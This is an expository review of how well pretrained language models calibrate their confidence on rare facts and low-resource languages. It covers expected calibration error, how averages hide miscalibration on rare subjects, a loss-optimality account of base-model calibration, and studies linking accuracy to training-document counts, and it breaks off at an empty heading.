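# Calibration of pretrained language models on rare facts and in low-resource languages

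## Calibration and how an average can hide errors on rare facts

Calibration is how closely the confidence attached to a set of predictions matches the share that are correct. Weather forecasters are well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, a well-calibrated language model is right on about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Readers can then use the model's confidence to decide which answers to check.

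Most published calibration figures are averages over hundreds or thousands of questions. Such an average can look good even if the model's confidence is far from its accuracy on a minority of the questions. This section is about questions that require rare knowledge, which includes obscure people, thinly documented facts, and anything asked in a language with little training text. A model is overconfident on these questions if its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower. The direction and size of the error depend on how one defines "confidence" and "rare", and on which average one takes.

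### What a language model's confidence is

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network so that it assigns more probability to the tokens that actually come next in a huge collection of text, the training corpus. A network with only this training is a base model. Developers usually then train it to follow requests, often with human or automated feedback, to produce an instruction-tuned model, the kind that public chatbots use.

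The way a base model is trained gives some reason to expect decent calibration. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the next token. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) notes that this penalty is lowest on average only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. If a phrase continues with "Paris" in 70% of cases, predicting 70% gives a lower average penalty than predicting 60% or 90%. But the "true" probabilities here are frequencies in text, which need not match the chance that an answer is correct. The effect is also weak where text is scarce. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), notes that the expected adjustment a fact brings about in training is proportional to how often the fact appears. A badly wrong probability for a fact mentioned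 once in the whole corpus adds almost nothing to the average penalty.

Instruction tuning changes the training objective again. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that human raters may prefer answers that sound sure. If so, training on their feedback would teach a model to report more confidence. Results for instruction-tuned models may therefore not apply to base models, or vice versa.

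Researchers obtain a confidence figure in several ways. One is to multiply the probabilities of the answer's successive tokens, as Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) did in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

For multiple-choice questions, they then divided this product by its sum over all the options. The product depends on how the answer is worded. In one of their examples, the probability of the correct answer rose from 0.04 to 0.94 when "dedicated" replaced "devoted". Repeated sampling avoids this problem. The researcher asks the same question many times and takes the share of answers that agree in meaning with the most common one. The researcher can also ask the model to give its confidence as a number alongside its answer, which works even when a company does not release token probabilities.

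Stated confidence is coarse, though. Michael and colleagues tested eleven instruction-tuned models, and on one task, 91% of the confidence figures from the six models without extended reasoning were multiples of five. In the three models that allowed a comparison, token probabilities also tended to be higher than stated confidence, although the reasoning the models wrote before answering biases these probabilities. Whether a model appears overconfident can therefore depend partly on how researchers measure its confidence.

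### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as follows:

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

No finite test can check this at every value of p, so researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against confidence. The points all fall on the diagonal if the model is perfectly calibrated, below it where the model is overconfident, and above it where the model is underconfident.

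The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × | acc(b) − conf(b) |

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and conf(b) is the average confidence of all answers in the bin. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 80% are correct, and 40 answers at 50% confidence, of which half are correct. Confidence and accuracy differ by 10 points in the first bin and 0 in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points.

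A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the example of ten pictures, seven of them cats, and a classifier that answers "cat" every time with 70% confidence. Its ECE is zero. A trivia model that gave its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer would also have an ECE of zero, but it would be just as confident on the questions it tends to get wrong, many of which are about rare facts.

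### What counts as rare

A small number of facts appear in text constantly, but most appear rarely. Their frequencies roughly follow a power law, and the many rarely mentioned facts form its long tail. Badhe and colleagues found no agreed definition of tail knowledge in the literature. Their survey covers rare entities, specialist knowledge, low-resource languages, and historical or cultural facts with little presence online. Researchers studying calibration need a measure of rarity they can compute, so they have used either counts in the training corpus or a proxy for those counts.

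To estimate how many training documents were relevant to a question, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, ran software over 2.1 terabytes of training text to identify the people, places and things mentioned in each document. This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" they then counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. A document can mention both without giving Dante's birthplace. The researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% held enough information to answer the question and another 27% held something relevant.

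Counts also miss indirect mentions. A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses sentences that call the football team "the Bills" or "the team", and adding "Buffalo" to the search also returns sentences about the city. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by labeling each mention in English Wikipedia, including pronouns, with the entity it refers to, and training small base models on the result. Retrieval using these labels kept precision above 97%, while the precision of string searches fell as low as 27%.

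Many studies use popularity as a proxy instead of counting how often a fact appears in a corpus. Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built PopQA, a widely used set of 14,000 questions, and measured the popularity of each question's subject by its monthly Wikipedia page views. They used page views because counting over large corpora is expensive or noisy, and because companies do not publish the corpora of models such as GPT-3. When a model's corpus is unpublished, counts from another corpus can stand in. Kandpal and colleagues compared five public corpora and found that their counts ranked trivia questions in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 (1 means an identical order, 0 no relation).

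Page views are a looser substitute for true counts in the training data. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) compared the two for OLMo, a family of models whose whole training corpus is public. The rank correlation averaged 0.76 across 2,000 entities, but 0.10, close to no relation, among the rarest entities of each type.

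Part of that collapse comes from the study's design. The researchers kept only the 200 rarest and the 200 most common entities of each type, which inflates the overall correlation, and any correlation shrinks within a narrow range. Still, when they asked the larger OLMo model to judge which of two entities is more popular, its rankings correlated with the counts at 0.31 within the same rare group. The order among rare entities evidently has some meaning that page views mostly don't reflect.

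Other comparisons vary widely. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) reports a rank correlation of only 0.26 between an entity's count in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and its count in a training corpus. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 0.81 for 525 concepts, whose mentions range from 49 for a video game to over 900,000 for Wikipedia itself. Popularity therefore separates famous entities from obscure ones well enough, but it is not reliable for ranking the obscure ones. Questions placed in the wrong group also make the two groups more alike, so a proxy will understate the difference between rare and common knowledge more often than it exaggerates it.

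In the Dante question, "rare" could describe the subject (Dante), the correct answer (Florence), the pairing of the two, or the language of the question. One of these can easily be rare while another is common. If a forgotten botanist was born in London, a question about the botanist's birthplace has a rare subject, a common answer and a rare pairing. A question about which primary school a famous singer attended has a common subject and a rare answer.

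Mallen and colleagues chose to measure the rarity of the subject because anyone can look it up without knowing the answer. It is a weaker guide to what a model has learned, because for the rarest facts what matters is how often the subject and answer appear together. In the data of Kandpal and colleagues, the number of documents mentioning the subject alone, or the answer alone, predicted accuracy over the full range of questions, but not for questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents.

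The frequency of the answer also matters, because common answers are easy to guess. Mallen and colleagues noticed that models often gave the dominant answer where few answers are possible, such as "red" for a colour, and that a person's nationality can be guessed from their name. A model can therefore be right about a rare subject without having learned anything about it. Sorting questions by the popularity of the correct answer also requires the answer key, which introduces its own selection effect.

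A fact that is common in English text may hardly appear in Amharic text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed a model through pretraining and found, across languages, a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that the model recalled it. Badhe and colleagues describe how the software that splits text into tokens, tuned mostly on English, breaks words of low-resource languages into many fragments. Confidence scores computed by multiplying token probabilities are therefore not directly comparable between languages, because the product has more factors in one language than in another.

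### An average of exactly 70%

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each with 70% confidence. It correctly answers 75% of the 800 questions about common subjects and 50% of the 200 questions about rare subjects.

| Questions about | Number | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common subjects | 800 | 600 | 75% | 70% | −5 points |
| Rare subjects | 200 | 100 | 50% | 70% | +20 points |
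| All subjects | 1,000 | 700 | 70% | 70% | 0 |

Overall accuracy is exactly 70%, the single point on the reliability diagram lies on the diagonal, and the ECE is zero. But the model is 20 points overconfident on the rare group and 5 points underconfident on the common one. A mismatch between confidence and accuracy that exists within a group but not in the average is called conditional miscalibration.

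Narrower bins do not reveal it. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, described a related cancellation, in which overconfident and underconfident predictions fall into the same bin and offset each other. Where those predictions differ in confidence, finer bins can separate them. Here every answer has the same confidence, so there is nothing to separate. Nor can any correction that looks only at the confidence figure repair the problem, because it would move both groups together. Lowering 70% to 50% would suit the rare questions and leave the common ones 25 points underconfident. (The statistical name for the error that remains is grouping loss.)

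The smaller the share of rare questions, the easier it is to miss errors on them. If a model is perfectly calibrated on average but overconfident by g points on rare questions, which make up a share w of the test, it must be underconfident by g × w / (1 − w) points on the rest. With w at 20% and g at 20 points, this gives the 5 points in the table. With w at 2%, underconfidence of only 0.4 points on the common questions offsets the same 20-point error, and that would be hard to notice. The average also depends on the mix of questions, so calibration is a property of the model and the test together. On a test with equal numbers of common and rare questions, the same model's accuracy drops to 62.5% and it is 7.5 points overconfident on average.

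### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who write about models and rare facts often slide between three statements: that accuracy falls in the tail, that confidence falls there too, and that confidence falls by less than accuracy does. Only the last is a claim of growing overconfidence. The relation between them is simple:

rise in overconfidence = fall in accuracy − fall in confidence

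Suppose a model has 75% accuracy and 75% confidence on common subjects, but only 50% accuracy on rare ones. If its confidence also drops to 50% on rare subjects, it remains perfectly calibrated even though it knows less about them. At 60% confidence it is overconfident by 10 points, and at 40% it is underconfident by 10 points. Lower accuracy and lower confidence on rare subjects are therefore each compatible with perfect calibration, overconfidence or underconfidence. If a model is underconfident by 10 points on common subjects, and its confidence relative to its accuracy is 10 points higher on rare ones, it is perfectly calibrated on the rare ones.

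Results on difficulty in general show how the third pattern can arise. Michael and colleagues asked their eleven models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and to state the probability that the guess would fall within a certain number of years. The true probability came from official life tables. When the margin narrowed from 20 years to one, average stated confidence fell from 80.5% to 34.2%, while the true probability fell from 92.0% to 9.6%. The models therefore went from being underconfident by about 12 points to being overconfident by about 25.

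Psychologists have long called this the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues favour the explanation that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it moves less than accuracy does when the difficulty changes. That explanation doesn't depend on rarity, but since models do worse on rare facts, the hard-easy effect alone would produce some extra overconfidence on them. To attribute overconfidence to rarity itself, a study has to compare rare and common questions that are equally hard for the model. The cause matters less to someone relying on the answer, because 20 points of overconfidence are just as misleading either way.

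High overconfidence on unfamiliar material does not settle the third claim either. *MSQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about different cultures, reports that most of the models it tested were between 20% and 50% accurate even where their stated confidence exceeded 90%. Those answers are severely overconfident, but showing that overconfidence grows with unfamiliarity requires the same measurement on familiar questions.

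### Comparing the ECE of two groups

Computing the ECE separately for common and rare questions would expose the hidden error in the 70% example, since the two groups would score 5 and 20 points. But it would not show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on either group. The formula takes the absolute value of each bin's error, so a group that is 10 points overconfident gets the same ECE as one that is 10 points underconfident.

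Michael and colleagues therefore report average confidence minus average accuracy next to the ECE. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) proposes much the same measure with the sign reversed, and notes that it can be zero for a model that is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. Its experiments suggest that this seldom matters, because most models erred in one direction for nearly all predictions. But the models of Michael and colleagues erred in both directions depending on difficulty, so that result is less reassuring here. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, split the calibration error exactly into an overconfident part and an underconfident part. Their method still conditions on confidence alone, so both parts would be zero on the 70% example unless someone separated the rare questions from the common ones.

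Sampling noise also makes it harder to compare groups that differ in accuracy. In a bin with few answers, the observed accuracy differs from the true accuracy by chance, and because ECE uses absolute values, deviations in either direction add to the error. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) shows that this inflation depends on accuracy and tends to be largest near 50% and smallest near 0 or 100%. For a perfectly calibrated model and a bin of 20 answers, chance alone produces an average error of about 9 percentage points at a true accuracy of 50%, and less than 4 at 95%. There are often few questions about rare facts, and if accuracy on them is also closer to 50% than accuracy on common ones, their ECE will look worse even when the calibration is identical.

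The distortion can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. When Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against classification error for a family of image classifiers, the number of bins determined whether the more accurate ones appeared better or worse calibrated.

The possible range of calibration errors also depends on a group's accuracy. A group with 20% accuracy can be overconfident by up to 80 points but underconfident by at most 20, and these limits swap at 80% accuracy. Equal ECEs in two such groups therefore do not mean that their confidence is equally bad.

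The difference between average confidence and average accuracy avoids the noise problem because it needs no bins and chance errors in opposite directions cancel. It still has a margin of error, which is easy to calculate. For the 200 rare questions in the example, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so an overconfidence of 20 points is unmistakable, but one of 5 points could easily be luck.

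## Base models tested on trivia and on hard factual questions

Base models are well calibrated when averaged over a whole set of questions, even if the questions were chosen for being hard. The main evidence comes from Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They ran more than 650 evaluations on base and instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The four datasets were TriviaQA, an older collection of trivia; SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that OpenAI built to be difficult for its own models; and GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct, which contain maths problems.

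The researchers also propose a mechanism that would make base models calibrated without anyone training them for it. It matters here as much as the results because it gives some idea of which errors pretraining should remove and which it could leave in place.

### Measuring confidence with fifty samples

Each prompt contained five example questions with answers from the same dataset, followed by a sixth question for the model to answer. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to every question from the model's own probabilities. For the factual questions, a second language model grouped the answers by meaning, so "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" counted as one answer. The model's semantic confidence is the share of samples in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%. The model scores a point if the largest group's answer is correct.

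They repeated this for up to 10,000 questions per dataset and computed a smoothed ECE, which behaves much like an ECE computed with bins five percentage points wide. They also varied the answer style. The example answers were single words or phrases in one version and full sentences with deliberately varied structure in another. On the maths problems, a third version had the model write out its reasoning first.

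In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) show that using the most common answer's share as confidence gives values that are too high on average, because the same samples determine both which answer is most common and what its share is. If a model would give each of two answers half the time, one will usually lead by luck in 50 samples, and the leader's average share is about 56%. With ten equally likely answers, the leader averages roughly 17% instead of 10%. The bias almost vanishes on questions with a clear favourite.

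Models presumably spread their answers more widely on obscure questions, so this upward bias would make them look a few points more overconfident there. Wang and colleagues avoid it by choosing the answer with one batch of samples and measuring its frequency in another. A good result on hard questions is slightly more impressive under the original measure, because the bias makes calibration look worse.

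### Results for base and instruction-tuned models

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on both the factual and the maths sets when they answered directly, whether in single words or full sentences. On OpenMathInstruct, the calibration error was between 1.7 and 3.1 points for the base versions of Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. It was about 50 points for the instruction-tuned versions when they answered in full sentences.

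Many of the other instruction-tuned models were also miscalibrated, usually overconfident. To see which part of the later training is responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The first was the base model. The second was trained further on example conversations, with the same next-token penalty as in pretraining. The third had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the answer a rater preferred over one the rater rejected. The third model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

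This suggests that preference training causes most of the harm to calibration, but the evidence comes from only three models in one family. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, examined versions of another model, Olmo 2, saved after successive stages of its later training, and found that all the training methods worsened calibration on TriviaQA. Nakkiran and colleagues likewise attribute the harm to "instruction-tuning procedures" in the abstract of their conference version, whereas they named reinforcement learning in the earlier version.

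Nakkiran and colleagues plotted each base model's calibration error against its accuracy and found no correlation. Models with a billion parameters or fewer were about as well calibrated as the largest. Earlier studies had found that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so the relationship between size and calibration may depend on the type of confidence measured.

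This result is encouraging for rare knowledge. A small model has learned fewer facts than a large one, so more of TriviaQA is unfamiliar to it. If unfamiliarity generally made base models overconfident, the small ones should have looked worse. Each model also answered an easier and a harder set of factual questions, and was usually calibrated on both. The hard-easy effect that Michael and colleagues found in instruction-tuned models would have produced more overconfidence on the harder set. But these results compare models and datasets, not a single model's answers on common and rare subjects within one dataset.

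Tan and colleagues ran a separate test on TriviaQA and three other sets of factual questions. They had base models score answers written by their instruction-tuned versions, using three model pairs with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Confidence was the average probability of the answer's tokens. The table gives the range of ECE over the three models, in percentage points.

| Questions | Scored by the instruction-tuned model itself | Scored by its base model |
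|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 17 to 34 | 3 to 11 |
| Natural Questions | 44 to 56 | 23 to 32 |
| WebQuestions | 36 to 45 | 16 to 20 |
| SQuAD | 45 to 60 | 21 to 32 |

The base model's scores are better on every dataset, but they are good only on TriviaQA. The measure may be part of the reason, because it averages the token probabilities, and this average can never be lower than their product, which is the probability of the answer. For example, if the first token of a three-token name has a probability of 40% and nearly determines the other two, which have 95% each, the product is 36% and the average is 77%. The base model is also scoring an answer that another model chose, which may not be the one it would have given most often itself. These figures therefore don't contradict the results from repeated sampling, but they do show that a confidence score can look calibrated on TriviaQA and be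 off by more than 20 points on other factual questions.

### How pretraining could produce calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues observe that a miscalibrated model could still lower its loss (the penalty that training minimizes). If a model is right only 60% of the time when its semantic confidence is 70%, it could predict text better by making every wording of its most likely answer somewhat less likely whenever its confidence is 70%. Pretraining adjusts the model to lower the loss, so it should already have made a change this simple.

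The algebra is short. Take a set of questions on which a model has confidence c and accuracy a. Multiply the probability of every wording of its favourite answer by a factor e^t, then rescale all the probabilities so that they again sum to one. A negative t lowers confidence and a positive t raises it. The average loss changes by

ln(1 − c + c·e^t) − a·t

The slope of this expression at t = 0 is c − a, which is the model's overconfidence. If the model is overconfident, the slope is positive and a small negative t reduces the loss; if it is underconfident, a small positive t reduces the loss. If c equals a, the slope is zero and, because the curve is convex, no change in t reduces the loss.

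Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, in general, a model's semantic confidence is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss on that set. The size of the adjustment may depend on the model's confidence, but on nothing else about the question. They call a model locally loss-optimal if no adjustment in a given family would lower its loss. This optimality is only local, so the model can still be far from the best possible predictor. It may get most answers wrong, as long as its confidence is correspondingly low.

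The theorem does not show that real models are locally loss-optimal. To argue that they are, the researchers assume that a base model has already made any improvement it could easily learn. They cite a proof of a related but weaker statement, that once the loss is minimized over somewhat larger networks, no adjustment that small networks can represent would lower it further. The assumption is still a modest conjecture for actual pretraining.

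It also needs to be true that the adjustment is easy to learn, and this is less obvious than it sounds. A language model produces one token at a time, so it has to start lowering the probability of "Paris" before it has settled on how to phrase the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the adjusted probability of each next token is proportional to the original probability times

1 + (e^t − 1)·g

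where g is the chance that the answer will end up being the favourite one if that token comes next. An opening such as "It's" leaves g roughly where it was, while "Paris" takes it close to 1. If the network can compute g along the way, as well as its confidence at the start, a small additional circuit is enough to make the adjustment. The proof establishes that such a circuit exists. Whether training would find it is again conjecture.

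The mechanism therefore implies that a base model should be calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers before writing anything, even if it cannot identify the correct one. This seems feasible for short factual questions but is difficult for long calculations, where the result depends on steps the model has not yet written.

The maths experiments fit this prediction. Base models that were calibrated when they answered immediately became underconfident when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a modest share of the samples. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's answers from the question alone. Across 15 combinations of model size and answer style, calibration was worse where the add-on predicted poorly, which was mainly when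 the model reasoned first. This test used only GSM8K, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how well the mechanism works for obscure facts.

The explanation also accounts for an apparent conflict with older work by Guo and colleagues, who found that image classifiers trained with the same type of loss were badly overconfident. Developers of classifiers often keep training after the loss on new examples has begun to rise, because accuracy is still improving. Developers of language models monitor the loss and usually stop before it rises.

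### What the mechanism implies for rare subjects

The theorem's adjustments depend only on confidence, so they guarantee calibration only on average. The model in the earlier 70% example is 20 points overconfident on rare subjects, but it still meets the theorem's condition exactly because c − a is zero over the whole set.

Nakkiran and colleagues measure calibration on each dataset separately, so even their own experiments require a stronger assumption than loss optimality over all the training text. A model that is optimal overall could still be overconfident on SimpleQA and underconfident elsewhere. They therefore assume local loss optimality on every evaluation set, which they consider plausible if the set resembles a reasonably large part of the training data. Questions about forgotten botanists might not meet that condition.

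Nakkiran and colleagues describe how their theorem extends to multicalibration, which means calibration within each of many groups. A model is calibrated on each of two groups if and only if it cannot lower its loss with adjustments that depend on both its confidence and the question's group. By the same reasoning as before, pretraining should produce calibration on each group if the model can easily predict its own answers and recognize the group. The researchers expect the model to recognize the group easily in their experiments because the four datasets look so different.

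The prompts make recognition even easier. Five SimpleQA questions in the prompt are strong evidence that the next one will also be difficult, so a model could lower its confidence on everything that follows. This may partly explain good calibration on both TriviaQA and SimpleQA. A user who asks a single obscure question provides no such evidence. Shuffling the two datasets together and putting the same five examples before every question could test whether the prompts have this effect.

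If the groups are common and rare subjects, the useful adjustment is to lower 70% confidence to 50% when the subject is rare. A model can learn this only if something in its internal computation separates rare subjects from common ones, and an unreliable signal will correct only part of the error. Suppose, in the 70% example, that a signal fires for 60% of the rare questions and 10% of the common ones. It flags 120 rare and 80 common questions, of which 60% are answered correctly, and leaves 800 questions with an accuracy of 72.5%. The lowest loss the model can reach using this signal comes from giving 60% confidence on the flagged questions and 72.5% on the rest. Its average confidence on rare subjects is then 65%, still 15 points too high.

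A rare language poses a different problem from a rare subject. A model can hardly fail to notice that a question is in Amharic, so the group is easy to recognize, but the amount of training text in which to learn the right adjustment is small. An obscure person may appear in an ordinary English sentence, where there is plenty of text but the name might be the only sign of rarity. (The theory also makes no promise about instruction-tuned models in any language.)

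Nakkiran and colleagues would also expect calibration to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, because the right answers differ from what people commonly write. Likewise, if the few pages that mention an obscure fact are wrong, a model could match its training text and still be overconfident in a wrong answer.

### How much the loss rewards a correction

Even where a model can recognize rare subjects, the reward for adjusting its confidence on them is small. If it is 70% confident and 50% accurate, moving confidence to 50% lowers the average loss per answer by

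0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.087 nats

A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. For comparison, a model loses 0.69 nats when it gives the correct token a probability of 50%. If one token in 10,000 is an answer of this kind, the saving is about 0.000009 nats per token of training text, which is too small to notice in the average loss.

A more general result by Nakkiran and colleagues relates a model's calibration error to how much it could still reduce its loss. For the loss used in pretraining, a model with a calibration error of e could reduce its loss by at least 2e² nats per answer. For an error of 20 percentage points, that is at least 0.08 nats, close to the 0.087 above. Because the error is squared, correcting small errors reduces the loss very little.

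A model can be very close to loss-optimal and still be badly miscalibrated on a small group of answers, because correcting an error in a group that makes up a share w of the answers reduces the average loss by only w times as much as correcting the same error in every answer. Suppose pretraining has made every adjustment that would reduce the average loss by more than 0.001 nats per answer. The overall calibration error is then below about 2 percentage points, but the error could be as large as 5 points in a group that makes up 20% of the answers, 16 points in one that makes up 2%, and 50 points in one that makes up 0.2%.

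This does not prove that such errors exist. If answers of the kind described make up one token in 10,000, a training run over ten trillion tokens would contain a billion of them. Each fact may appear only a few times, but a model can use all of them together to learn a general rule to be less confident about unfamiliar names, and a billion examples seems like enough. How well it learns the rule probably depends on how clearly it can recognize an unfamiliar name and on whether one adjustment suits the whole group. A correction that works for obscure footballers but not obscure chemists has to be learned from fewer examples and reduces the training loss by less.

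### How far SimpleQA represents rare knowledge

SimpleQA is the closest thing in these experiments to a test of rare knowledge. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI assembled its 4,326 questions. Human trainers wrote questions with a single answer that would not change over time, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). They then looked at four answers from OpenAI models and kept the question only if at least one was wrong. A second trainer had to arrive at the same answer independently. The researchers tested eight OpenAI and Anthropic models, and o1-preview did best, answering 43% of the questions correctly. GPT-4o answered 38% correctly, and the smaller GPT-4o mini answered 9%.

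Wei and colleagues also measured the calibration of four OpenAI models, all trained beyond the base stage. When asked to state their confidence as a percentage, the models consistently overstated it. When the researchers asked each question 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer as the measure of confidence, accuracy rose with frequency in every model, and the two were roughly equal for o1-preview. The researchers grouped answers by matching the text, so different wordings of the same answer can be counted separately, which makes a model look less confident than it is. Still, a model with further training can evidently be well calibrated on hard questions when its confidence is measured by repeated sampling.

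The good results for base models on SimpleQA are evidence against a general tendency to be overconfident about rare facts. A large tendency of this kind should show up in SimpleQA, which consists mostly of obscure details and has few easy questions to offset it. If 70% of the questions concerned rare knowledge and a model were 15 points overconfident on them, it would have to be 35 points underconfident on the remaining 30% to look calibrated on average.

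The selection of questions strengthens this evidence somewhat, because choosing questions that a model got wrong makes it look overconfident. For example, a perfectly calibrated model might be 90% confident on each of 1,000 questions, so that its usual answer is right on 900 of them. Four sampled answers will include at least one mistake on about 310 of those 900 questions and on nearly all of the other 100. If the trainers keep only the questions with a mistake, the model is right on about 310 out of 410, or 76%, and appears 14 points overconfident. The actual filter used answers from several versions of GPT-4 and later also GPT-3.5, so the effect on an unrelated base model should be weaker. But it is probably in the same direction, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models.

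SimpleQA still leaves the question open because it selects for difficulty, and difficult facts are not always about rare subjects. One question is about the exact day an album by Carrie Underwood, a famous singer, was certified gold. A third of the answers are dates. Questions about obscure people whose details are easy to guess are likely to be underrepresented, because the models would often have answered them correctly.

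The verification rules also exclude the most thinly documented facts, because every answer needed support from at least two different websites. Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of the questions.

Low accuracy also limits what can be learned from the dataset. If a model answers 5% of the questions correctly and is calibrated on average, its average confidence must also be about 5%. The calibration error then mostly reflects low-confidence answers. Confident answers about obscure subjects are more likely to mislead users, but there may be too few of them to affect the average much. If 2% of the answers have 80% confidence and only 40% accuracy, they add less than one point to the ECE.

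SimpleQA mixes better-known and more obscure subjects, and calibration errors on the two can cancel in the average. Nakkiran and colleagues report their results by model, dataset and style of answer. Grouping the same answers by the popularity of the subject, and comparing average confidence with accuracy in each group, would directly test for the errors that their theory permits.

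## Accuracy and the number of training documents about a fact

Base models answer far fewer questions correctly when few of their training documents mention the relevant fact. In the founding study, Kandpal and colleagues counted documents directly in the training corpora instead of using a proxy such as page views. They recorded only whether each answer was right, so their results show how much confidence must fall on rare facts for a model to stay calibrated, but not whether it does.

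### Finding the relevant documents

A document is relevant if it mentions both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer, such as Dante and Florence. Kandpal and colleagues found these documents with an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to entries in a database such as Wikidata.

They ran the same program on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. If a question mentioned several entities, they used the one that shared the most documents with the answer. They dropped questions in which the linker found no entity. They also dropped questions with no relevant documents, because a count of zero probably meant that the linker had failed. The study therefore has no results for facts that are truly absent from the corpus.

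The main tests used two families of base models. BLOOM models have 560 million to 176 billion parameters and were trained on the ROOTS corpus, whose English part holds 490 gigabytes. GPT-Neo models have 125 million to 20 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, which holds 825 gigabytes of mostly English text. The researchers also tested GPT-3, but had to estimate its document counts from another corpus. Each prompt contained four example questions with answers. The model generated the most likely token at each step, and its answer was marked correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one.

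### Accuracy at low and high counts

The largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around ten relevant training documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Accuracy rose with the number of these documents in every model tested, and the pattern was similar on Natural Questions. Accuracy also depended on model size. The largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest on TriviaQA questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents.

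To be calibrated at both ends of this range, the largest BLOOM model would need an average confidence at least 30 percentage points lower on facts covered by ten training documents than on facts covered by 10,000.

Most TriviaQA questions are about facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant training documents. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are well calibrated on TriviaQA, but this result therefore mainly concerns fairly common knowledge. A large calibration error on facts with ten documents would barely change the average.

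Models answer questions about rare facts less accurately because they lack the facts, not because the questions are harder to understand. Kandpal and colleagues found that the human annotators of Natural Questions, who could read the relevant Wikipedia text, were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. GPT-Neo models followed roughly the same trend when the prompt included a paragraph containing the answer.

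### Removing documents and retraining

To test whether the documents cause the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte corpus of web pages. They grouped TriviaQA questions by their number of relevant documents, drew 100 questions from each group, and deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of the corpus. A second model, trained on the remaining documents, did much worse than the first on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion.

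The two models differed little on questions that had only a few relevant documents to begin with, because the first model had rarely answered those correctly either. The experiment is therefore good evidence that documents about common facts produce correct answers. It could detect little effect for rare facts, because going from five documents to none can't lower accuracy much when it is already close to zero. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall, so the researchers compared the two only on questions whose documents they had deleted.

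*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) shows that a few dozen sentences can change a model's preferences. The researchers continued training existing models on invented material about pairs of people, with exactly 40 sentences per person, and varied how often each person appeared together with an institution. The models' preference between the two names shifted towards the person who had appeared with the institution more often. The size of the shift differed about tenfold between a Llama model and a Ministral model, but its direction was stable. Because continued training delivers the new sentences in a concentrated dose, the result is weak evidence about the effect of 40 sentences scattered over trillions of tokens.

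### The forecast for larger models

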